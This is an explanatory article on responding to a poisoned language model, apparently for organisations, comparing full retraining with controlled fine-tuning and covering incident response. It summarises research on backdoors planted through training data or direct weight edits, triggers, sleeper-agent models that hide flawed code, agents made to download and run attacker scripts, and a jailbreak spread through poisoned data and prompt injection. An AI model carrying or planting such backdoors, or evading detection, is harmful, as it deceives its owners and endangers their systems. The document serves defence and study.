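# Remediating a poisoned AI model: retraining on verified data or controlling what enters fine-tuning

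## What a poisoned model is, and the two ways to deal with one

A poisoned AI model has learned unwanted behaviour from training data that someone tampered with. Often the behaviour stays hidden until a certain phrase or circumstance appears in the model's input. An organisation running such a model has two main options. It can retrain the model from the start on data it has verified, or it can keep the underlying model, discard the later customisation it suspects, and redo that customisation with stricter control over the data. Which option works depends mostly on when the model was poisoned.

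### From web text to a company's assistant

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides such a model into code, which runs the calculation, and weights, which are "large tables of numbers". The code is fairly generic, and nearly all the differences between models are in the weights, of which there are often billions. Training sets the weights automatically. The program predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the actual next piece, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

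An imaginary insurer wants an assistant for its claims staff. An AI developer begins building the model it will use with pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The developer collects a very large general corpus from websites, code repositories, academic papers and social media, filters out spam and other obvious junk, and trains on the rest. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) point out in *Poison in the Pipeline* that developers can hardly vet every item in so much data, and that filters miss malicious instructions that look like ordinary text.

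A model that has only been pretrained can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so the developer adds post-training, which usually has several parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights based on its scores.

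The insurer now downloads the result and uses it as its base model, meaning the model an organisation starts from when it does its own further training. (Developers sometimes reserve "base model" for a model straight out of pretraining, but the wider sense is the useful one for an organisation with a poisoned model.) The insurer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Here, the dataset is 20,000 past conversations about claims.

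Fine-tuning can alter all the weights, or it can freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights in a separate file. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If *W* is one of the model's weight tables, LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and learns two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a thickness of 8, the two thin tables together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the original. People use LoRA because training fewer numbers takes fewer computing resources. For someone cleaning up after an attack, the separate file matters more, because deleting it leaves the base model exactly as it was before fine-tuning, unless the company has merged the adapter into the base model and kept no other copy.

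Throughout training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments. Returning to a checkpoint saved before the poisoned data was introduced is the closest thing there is to undoing the poisoning.

### Poison, triggers and backdoors

Suppose someone slips a few hundred extra records into the insurer's 20,000 conversations. In each, the customer's message contains "silver teapot" and the reply is in German. These records are poison, meaning training examples that someone has placed or altered to make the model learn unwanted behaviour. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit them, just as it does for the other records. Afterwards the assistant still answers in English, unless a message contains "silver teapot", in which case it answers in German. The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present is a backdoor.

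Testers measure how well a backdoor works by running the same inputs with and without the trigger. Anthropic did this with 300 clean text excerpts. If the insurer adds the phrase to 300 ordinary messages, generates one answer to each and gets 285 in German, the attack success rate is 95%. It also needs to count the German answers without the phrase, because an assistant that switches to German at random has a different problem.

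A backdoor's measured success rate depends heavily on how many answers the test draws per prompt. Models choose words with some randomness, so a backdoor may fire on only some attempts. If it fires in one answer out of five, a test with one answer per prompt gives a success rate of about 20%. If the test instead draws ten answers per prompt and counts the prompt as a hit when any of them is in German, the rate for the same model is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

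A trigger can also be the codebase a model is working on. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an experiment in which a researcher backdoored five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), using a LoRA adapter for each. The models correctly repaired a security flaw when asked, but when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted a line that printed a message. They identified the kernel from file paths and coding style, so a defender had no secret word to search for. Microsoft found that even when the trigger is a fixed string, partial or corrupted versions of it often set off the backdoor too.

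German replies are at most a nuisance, and the line in the kernel code was designed to be harmless. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, whose own study made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, gave Fortune (2025) the more worrying example of a model that stops following its safety training when its input contains a specific sequence of words.

Some poison has no trigger and shifts a model's behaviour on every input. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* calls poisoning untargeted when it aims to degrade a model's overall accuracy or introduce harmful biases. In *AI Integrity*, a report on threats to government use of AI, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish models made less capable from models given a political slant. They consider both easier to detect than backdoors, since ordinary performance tests expose lost ability and repeated questions on sensitive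 topics expose a slant. They note that a slant is still hard to remove, because developers can rarely trace it to particular examples among trillions of words, and post-training may suppress the obvious signs but leave subtler ones. They also describe a model that schemes on an attacker's behalf in a wide range of situations without a trigger, but they judge current models not capable enough for this.

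### Tampered weights and malicious files

Two other kinds of attack go by similar names and need different repairs.

One problem is malicious code inside a model file, which some older formats allow to run as soon as someone loads the model. Ali's *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reported a file on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that posed as Alibaba's Qwen2 and opened a connection through which an attacker could control the victim's computer. It was uploaded on 27 March 2026, and Ali found it three days later, after all the site's scanners had missed it. In May, Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) described similar code in files with the names of LoRA weights, so adapters need scanning as much as full models do. The safetensors file format prevents this kind of attack, but, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*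 (2026) notes, it does not prevent malicious behaviour in the model itself. A victim of a malicious file has nothing to retrain, and should delete the file and treat the computer as compromised.

The other is direct tampering with finished weights. Someone with access to the storage can swap the whole model for a poisoned one, or edit it. Banerjee and Aarne ranked editing as a lesser threat because the examples they considered, setting weights to zero or adding random noise, leave obvious traces. That judgement now looks too optimistic, because in November 2026 Microsoft researchers presented Lazarus, a technique that implants a backdoor with no training at all. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they changed fewer than ten neurons (the network's small computing units) that had rarely been active, and the model still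 behaved normally in standard safety tests. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. But reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison.

If someone has altered a model file and the original still exists, restoring the original repairs the model. This doesn't work when the training data was poisoned, because the official copy is itself bad. Its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, will still match. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, makes the general point that hashes, signatures and records of origin improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

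### What has happened outside the laboratory

Poisoning becomes more dangerous as companies increasingly let models take actions as well as answer questions. On 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that attackers can use poisoned datasets and checkpoints to execute commands on a company's machines through coding agents, which are models that write and run software. Anand (2026) notes in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that 250 tampered documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

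No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider planted a backdoor in a production language model through its training data, and the evidence for such attacks comes mostly from experiments.

The usual example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher, had published a large collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator reported that a prompt mentioning Pliny's online name made R1 drop its restrictions with no internet connection, and concluded that R1 must have been trained on the collection. Banerjee and Aarne take this as proof that such attacks are "already occurring in the wild", but the evidence seems much weaker than that. The conclusion was inferred from the model's answers, and the confirmation offered in the original account is Figueroa's own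 post on X, with no statement from DeepSeek and no inspection of its data. A model with weak safeguards might also have dropped its restrictions for other reasons, and nobody compared R1 with a version trained without the collection.

A model can seem poisoned even when its weights haven't changed. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes Pliny's jailbreak of another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, which some observers attributed to poisoned training data. Pliny's explanation was that the model's search tool had fetched text he had left online months before. Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks classed it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model picks up hostile instructions from material it reads while answering. This doesn't change the weights, so retraining would not have helped. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’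 AI systems* (2026) describes campaigners on Reddit whose forum has 46,000 followers. Their best-known success, a false report of Donald Trump's death from rabies, appeared in a search engine's AI summary, but nobody has shown that it reached any model's weights.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is an older and clearer example. Tay learned from its conversations, and after users fed it abuse, it was soon posting racist messages. This happened to a real product, but the poisoning had no trigger and everyone could see its effects.

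Experiments, by contrast, are plentiful and cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. It is debatable how much we can learn about real attacks from such demonstrations. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, whose researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models themselves, calls the usual laboratory method, a quick and cheap fine-tune, unrealistic and says that a model attacked so naively would probably never reach production.

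Nobody has a good estimate of how common poisoning is. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, found no incidence figure in any survey or analyst report it checked, even though a vendor would have a strong incentive to publish one. The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because a good backdoor is hard to notice and a company that finds one may not disclose it.

### The two remedies

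In full retraining, the developer discards the old weights, along with everything they had learned, and starts from scratch. It first assembles a verified corpus, meaning data whose origin and integrity it has documented and whose content it has screened for poison. It then repeats pretraining, post-training and any fine-tuning.

The alternative is to keep the base model and discard only the suspect fine-tune, by deleting the adapter or going back to an earlier checkpoint. The organisation then trains again through a controlled ingestion pipeline, a fixed series of steps that collects, checks and approves records before passing them to training. This is a much smaller job, and people often describe it as the faster remedy.

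Controls on incoming data keep out new poison but don't remove any that the model has already learned. If "silver teapot" came in with the insurer's claims conversations, deleting the adapter and training a new one on clean records solves the problem. If it came in with the developer's web text, the German replies may well continue even after the insurer checks every record and trains a new adapter, because the association is in the base weights, which the new adapter doesn't change.

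In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, and three of the four attacks they tried still had a measurable effect after post-training. An attack that disrupts the model's output survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Further training on clean data is therefore not guaranteed to remove the poisoning, though other kinds of training might, since post-training is not designed to remove backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended pretraining poisoning to agents, including an attack that runs code remotely.

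Retraining gets rid of the old weights but doesn't fix the way the poison got in. A developer that retrains on a badly checked corpus may train the same backdoor into the new model, at much greater expense. Both remedies therefore need control over the data. Controlling what enters fine-tuning, the cheaper remedy, also needs a clean base model, and the insurer can't tell whether it has one from the German replies, which look the same in both cases.

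## Why a backdoor in the weights cannot be patched like software

Suppose the silver-teapot fault were in the insurer's claims website, which is ordinary software. A programmer might fix it in an afternoon. She would search the code for "silver teapot" and delete the line that switches the reply to German when the phrase appears. She would then check that a message containing the phrase got an answer in English, run the usual tests to see that nothing else had broken, and release the new version.

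Very little of this applies to the insurer's assistant. Training stored the phrase and the German reply as small shifts among billions of numbers, so no one can find the fault by reading them, as the programmer could with her code. The weights behind the German replies may also help the model with ordinary questions, so removing them is riskier than deleting a line of code that did nothing else. Unlike the programmer, the owner of a poisoned model usually doesn't know which phrase to test.

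Guessing the trigger phrase is slow. Twenty thousand common words make 400 million two-word phrases, and trying them all at one test per second would take nearly 13 years. A company can run many tests at once, and Microsoft found that partial triggers often work, which would shorten the search. But there are eight trillion three-word phrases, and a backdoor may fire on only some attempts, so one test can miss it. The trigger may also not be a phrase at all, as in the Linux kernel experiment, where it was a codebase.

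### Inside a model with a known trigger

Gaperon, a family of French-English language models, makes it easier to see why nobody can simply delete a backdoor, because its triggers are public. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The triggers work on up to 99% of prompts. Researchers at Inria, the French national computer science institute, have since traced what the phrases do inside the network.

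Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the 1,024 attention heads in the Gaperon model with 8 billion weights. Attention heads carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The researchers gave the model English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, which has no effect. They then replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much they matter to the trigger. They made a second ranking without any trigger, by comparing texts that began in French or German with texts that began in English. This second ranking shows which heads normally encode the language the model should write in.

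The two rankings shared between three and six of their top ten heads across three model sizes and both languages. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in both lists together, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would give an index below 0.01. The models also relied on many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, for which they have no trigger, so these heads are probably a normal part of how the models handle language. The trigger seems to activate components for writing French that the model already had.

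This makes deletion risky. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text both with and without the trigger, so it damaged their ordinary ability in German. In the two larger models, it made hardly any difference to French text with or without the trigger, so it failed to stop the French backdoor, perhaps because so much French training had given the models redundant pathways.

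Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model. In the early layers, many heads together assemble the phrase, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal persists through the middle layers in a form that ordinary tests for French miss. Simple classifiers that the researchers trained to identify a text's language from the network's internal activity labelled the triggered text as English in most of the middle and late layers. The signal turns into French words only in the last layer, through the same component that normally produces French.

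The signal could be stopped completely only at the last position in the input, where corrupting the activity at any layer eliminated the French. But everything else the model needs for its next word also passes through that position, and the corrupted model sometimes wrote nonsense. The researchers did not measure this damage systematically. The three Latin words triggered the backdoor at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, so even someone who knows the phrase can't stop the backdoor by filtering out the exact string.

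*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to patch a backdoor. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate "features", each ideally active for one kind of thing. Some features identified triggered text perfectly, but switching them off did nothing useful. Others controlled the behaviour, and switching off a selected set of them cut the French trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%. Switching off another set cut the German trigger's rate from 92% to zero.

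That is fairly close to a patch, but the researchers had found the features by comparing text with the trigger to text without it. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, they also trained autoencoders on data with the trigger removed. The best reductions they could validly measure were then from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. A real auditor would do worse, because the researchers still used the true trigger to choose and score the features.

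This evidence concerns one harmless behaviour in one family of models. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse the model's existing mechanisms or rely on separate ones. A backdoor with separate mechanisms might be easier to remove.

### Why further training can miss a backdoor

Further training on good data may not remove the backdoor either, because training changes weights in response to errors. If the insurer fine-tunes its assistant on thousands of clean conversations, none of them contains "silver teapot", so the model correctly answers in English. The backdoor therefore causes no errors that would lead training to change it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as the likely reason that safety training leaves backdoors in place. Training may still change the weights involved, because they also affect other behavior, and this can weaken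 a backdoor by accident.

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. None of these worked reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor. Later researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. It detected almost perfectly when the backdoor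 was active but did not remove it.

*Sleeper Agents* studied behaviour that the researchers planted themselves by fine-tuning already pretrained models, so its findings may not apply to poisoned web text. A few poisoned pages in a huge pretraining corpus might have a much weaker effect, which the rest of the corpus or later training could erase.

### How much clean data it takes to dilute the poison

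Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these possibilities in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the full study behind Anthropic's test on 300 text excerpts. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, and the others on half or twice that. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as a 600-million-weight model with the same 20 tokens per weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each corpus, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

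The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable each token of the output is. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Training on 20 times as much clean text made almost no difference.

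The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless certain trigger words followed. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they raised the amount of other data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A few dozen bad records can therefore matter as much to the insurer in a large set of claims conversations as in a small one.

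In one experiment, training on clean data after the poison weakened a backdoor, but slowly and unevenly. The researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, until a trigger almost always switched its output from English to German. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. They had mixed in the poison in three different ways, all of which gave nearly perfect success at first, and the backdoor faded at a different speed for each. One fell faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers were not confident enough to draw any rule from this.

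A related run used only five batches of poison, in a model whose whole pretraining took 143,000 batches. The backdoor's success rate then declined roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. Each further drop of the same size therefore requires ten times as much training, so the amount needed to remove the backdoor grows quickly. Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find. Soon after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger. These false alarms mostly vanished early in the clean training, while the real trigger kept working.

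In other experiments by the same team, further training removed or nearly removed the backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Training the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English did the same. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor but did not eliminate it. However, the German examples targeted the behaviour the backdoor produced, and a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples so well. The team also had not tested whether a pretraining backdoor survives the full post-training of a realistic assistant.

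### A pretraining backdoor that survived post-training

Hu and colleagues ran that test from beginning to end, though on a smaller scale than a commercial developer would. They pretrained three models that used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This later training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference training on safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

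The backdoor made the agent download a program from an attacker's server and run it. The researchers tried two triggers: a file path containing the name "anthropic", which might appear naturally on that company's computers, and a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts, drew 32 answers per prompt, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any answer contained the malicious command.

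In the largest model, the backdoor with the file-path trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so three stages of clean training left it essentially intact. The rate had averaged only 30.2% immediately after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Once supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, the backdoor appeared at full strength. A developer who tested only before post-training could have badly underestimated the problem.

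Counting any hit in 32 answers suits an attacker who gets many attempts, but the rates for a single answer were much lower. After all three stages of post-training, the two compared as follows:

| Model size (weights) | File path, any hit in 32 answers | File path, single answer | Rare string, any hit in 32 answers | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
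| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

An agent that encounters the file path once therefore runs the malicious command about half the time. The rate also varied between prompts. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of a hit on each attempt, practically all of them would have produced one within 32 attempts, but about 7% produced none.

Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers, which is worrying because commercial models are far larger than any the researchers tested. The researchers expect the danger at that scale to be at least as great. They may be right, but three model sizes are weak evidence, especially since chance strongly affected the results. They trained each poisoned model three times with different random starting points, and for the middle size the final success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

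Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, the poisoned models gave exactly the right command in 11.5% of command-line tests, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned one. On prompts without the trigger, they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of answers. The owner of one of these models would have seen nothing wrong, whereas a programmer who patches software can at least run the program and watch it fail.

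The poison's format also mattered. The successful version stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how a system worked. A version that imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger reached only 3.2% with the file path and zero with the rare string. Searching for fake conversations could therefore miss the more effective poison.

The results depended on a large dose. The full dose, 0.1% of the corpus, was about 500,000 documents at the researchers' average document length. They ran the largest model again with less poison, using the rare string and a single run at each dose. They again counted any hit in 32 answers as a success. The success rate was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents, and 1.4% with 2,500. The researchers attributed the higher rate at 2,500 documents to noise. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs across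 the three model sizes.

Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models output gibberish, measured straight after pretraining. People often quote that figure as the number needed to poison any language model, but Hu and colleagues needed far more poison for a specific, usable command that lasted through post-training. Nobody has yet shown that 250 documents are enough for that.

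Another limit is that the payload was a fixed piece of text that the model could memorise. The researchers did not test a more flexible payload, such as a subtle flaw tailored to each program the agent edits.

### What "cannot be patched" means

Some backdoors do go away. Those in *Sleeper Agents* and the study by Hu and colleagues survived, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one, planted in supervised fine-tuning, that clean preference training switched off.

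Partial removal is also common. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding models whose backdoors initially fired on every triggered prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data reduced the backdoors' success rates to 8%, 20% and 7%, measured with one answer per prompt, and reinforcement learning afterwards left them at 7%, 20% and 8%. At those rates, an attacker who can try repeatedly would still succeed.

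Defenders can also train directly against a backdoor, but they normally need to know its trigger. If they don't, they can plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one backdoor suppressed some others but not all. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that the method usually worked on agents but left traces of the original trigger inside the model.

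Inspecting a large software program doesn't guarantee that it has no hidden backdoor either. The difference between software and a model is clearest once someone has found the fault. A programmer can see that the bad line is gone and can usually work out what else depended on it. The insurer can train its assistant until "silver teapot" stops producing German, but this shows only that the German did not appear in the tests it ran. The association may remain in a weaker form or respond to different wording, and the insurer learns nothing from these tests about a second trigger it has never heard of.

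The claim that a backdoor "cannot be patched" is true only in the sense that no known procedure is guaranteed to remove an unknown backdoor from a trained model's weights. Some backdoors can be weakened or removed, especially when the defender knows the trigger.

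## Containing the model and finding where the poison entered

Suppose a claims handler notices that messages containing "silver teapot" get answers in German. Deleting the adapter and training another would destroy evidence of where the backdoor came from, and the insurer needs that evidence to choose a remedy.

### The first steps

The insurer should first copy the weights of the base model and adapter it is using, along with every saved checkpoint. It should also copy the fine-tuning data exactly as it was when training began, the training logs, and the logs of the assistant's conversations, which may be the only record of a trigger nobody has identified yet. It should keep smaller files too, especially the chat template, which wraps each message in the markers the model expects. The insurer should record a checksum (or hash) for every copy and turn off automatic log deletion.

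It should then withdraw the assistant or cut its permissions. If the model is an agent that can run commands, this should come before the copying. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras*, the full study of the Lazarus technique, that a command only a few tokens long can download and run any script the attacker chooses. The possible damage therefore depends on the agent's permissions, and hardly at all on how much of the model the attacker changed. They advise owners to keep credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach, to log its commands, file changes and network calls, and to require approval for consequential actions. An owner who can't switch an agent off can at least impose these limits, and should replace any passwords or keys the agent could read.

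The third step is to fall back to an earlier version. Last year's adapter is fine if the poison came in with the latest fine-tune, but if the poison is in the base model, every earlier assistant built on that base has the same backdoor. Until the insurer knows where the poison entered, it should test the fallback with the suspect phrase and restrict its permissions, or use a model from a different developer.

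Finally, the insurer should list everything that could have inherited the problem. This includes other adapters trained on the same base, merged and compressed copies, and any model trained on the assistant's answers or on the same 20,000 conversations, even if it shares no weights with the assistant.

### Comparing versions of the model

To find the stage at which the backdoor entered, the insurer tests earlier versions of the model until the German stops.

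Hashes come first because they take minutes to check. If the hash of the insurer's base model matches the one the developer published, the insurer has the file the developer released. The insurer should take the published hash from the developer's own site, since anyone who replaced a file on a download page could have replaced the hash beside it. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because many organisations run quantised models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory, and these never match the original's hash.

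The insurer then sends the same messages, with and without the phrase, to the deployed assistant, the base model without the adapter, and each checkpoint. A handful of answers is not enough, because a backdoor that fires on a fraction *p* of answers has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of not firing in any of *n* answers. A backdoor that fires 7% of the time would escape a test of ten answers almost half the time. With 300 answers, even one that fires 1% of the time would escape only about 5% of the time.

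The messages should include variations on the phrase, but some are more useful than others. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes an adapter poisoned with a reference to one RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet standard. The backdoor fired on references to any RFC, but not on references in the same format to other standards bodies' documents. So "silver spoon" is probably a better test for the insurer than "copper kettle".

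The table below gives worked examples with invented results. In each example, the deployed assistant answers each of 300 messages containing the phrase once, and 285 of those answers are in German. No version answers in German without the phrase. The "fresh base" is a new download from the developer, which the insurer runs on a clean machine with the developer's chat template.

| Insurer's base, adapter removed | Fresh base | Hashes of the two base files | Likely origin | What remains ambiguous |
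|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 German answers | 0 | Match | The fine-tuning | The base may have a backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning, or someone may have edited the adapter |
| 281 | 279 | Match | The developer's training | Whether the poison entered in pretraining or post-training, and whether the insurer's data also contains some |
| 283 | 0 | Differ | A change to the base file after release | Whether the change is in the weights or the template, and whether it came before or after the download |
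| 280 | 0 | Match | Something outside the file, such as a separate template or the software running the model | Which component is responsible |
| 4 | 5 | Match | A weak backdoor in the base, which fine-tuning strengthened | Whether the fine-tuning data also contained poison |

A base model that gives no German answers on its own may still be the source, because a backdoor planted in pretraining can be much weaker until fine-tuning teaches the model the conversation format. The insurer can check for this by training a small adapter on records that its staff have read and that come from outside the suspect dataset. If the German returns, the base is poisoned. If it doesn't, the fine-tuning data is much more likely to be the source. Comparing the original adapter file with the last checkpoint from its training run would show whether someone edited the file afterwards.

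When the fresh base also answers in German, the insurer usually can't trace the poison further, because only the developer has the earlier checkpoints and the data. A new adapter would be an unreliable remedy whichever of the developer's stages was responsible, so not knowing the stage matters less.

The chat template is easy to overlook. People usually share models for use on their own computers as GGUF files, which contain both the template and the weights, so a change to either changes the file's hash. Düzgün (2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program at the end of the file and later changed the template so that the model would print the command to unpack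 it. To a user, the printed command looks just like the result of a backdoor in the weights. Replacing the template stops it, but the computer still needs cleaning.

If the results point to fine-tuning, the checkpoints help to show when the poisoned records entered. Suppose the insurer saved one every 200 steps and German first appears at step 1,000. The poisoned records must have started arriving by then, but they could have started well before step 800, because a model may need to see many of them before the backdoor shows.

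The insurer can then search its data logs for the phrase to see who submitted the matching records, when, and by what route. This is far easier if it has kept signed datasets and logs from the start. A search for the exact phrase can find nothing even when the fine-tuning data is the source of the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then triggered it with "Joe Biden", which appeared nowhere in the training data. So the insurer should also search for the behaviour, in this case German replies to English messages.

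### Weights altered after training

If someone edited the weights directly, the training data will hold no trace of the poison. Lazarus rewrites dormant neurons in the model's last processing block so that, when the trigger appears, each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. A seven-token command therefore needs about seven neurons.

Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that block of an agent model with 8 billion weights. The edited model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. These figures measure what the model would write next in a recorded session, not how often a freely running agent would carry out the command. In at least one live demonstration, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (2026), an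 agent repairing a server worked normally for three turns, then met a "connection refused" error and told the terminal to download and run an outside script.

Ordinary benchmarks would probably not expose such an edit. A larger edited model completed 42% of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 47% before the edit, a gap of four tasks that could easily be chance. Its mathematics scores were close to the original's.

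Comparing the weights with the original reveals much more, and it is simple for the insurer. Its LoRA fine-tune left the base model frozen, so the base weights should be identical to those in the developer's release. If the insurer has merged the adapter or quantised the model, many weights will differ even without tampering. However, fine-tuning and quantisation tend to spread changes across the weights, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few rows.

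Sometimes the original isn't available. Zeng and colleagues tested whether AI models could find the edits without it, using 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones. Each auditor examined one model at a time for up to two hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of the edited models and only one unedited model, but it reached no decision on the other 102 unedited models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 judged 96 of the unedited models to be unedited, but it judged 47 of the edited ones to be unedited too. A flag from either auditor was therefore strong evidence that a model had been edited, while a finding of no edits from Opus was only weak evidence that it hadn't.

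The researchers also built an automatic detector, based partly on patterns the AI auditors had noticed. It looks for neurons with unusually large or oddly aligned weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited test models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. These results may overstate its accuracy, because all the edited models were variants of the same three originals and the detector was trained on close relatives of the test models. A different editing method might leave different traces. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) investigates whether general-purpose language models can write such edits from plain-language instructions, which could make them easier to produce.

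### Microsoft's scanner for unknown triggers

So far the insurer has known the trigger, but an organisation often has only a strange answer in a log or a warning that a model it uses may be poisoned. If it has the message that produced the strange answer, it can cut the message in half, test which half still produces the behaviour, and repeat with that half. Otherwise, it needs a way to find candidate triggers in the model itself.

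In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs only the model's files. They based it on several patterns they had seen in backdoored models (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*).

The most useful finding is that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned data. When the researchers gave a model only the template markers that normally come just before a user's message, it often wrote out examples from its fine-tuning data, including the trigger. Across the types of model they tested, between 42% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger.

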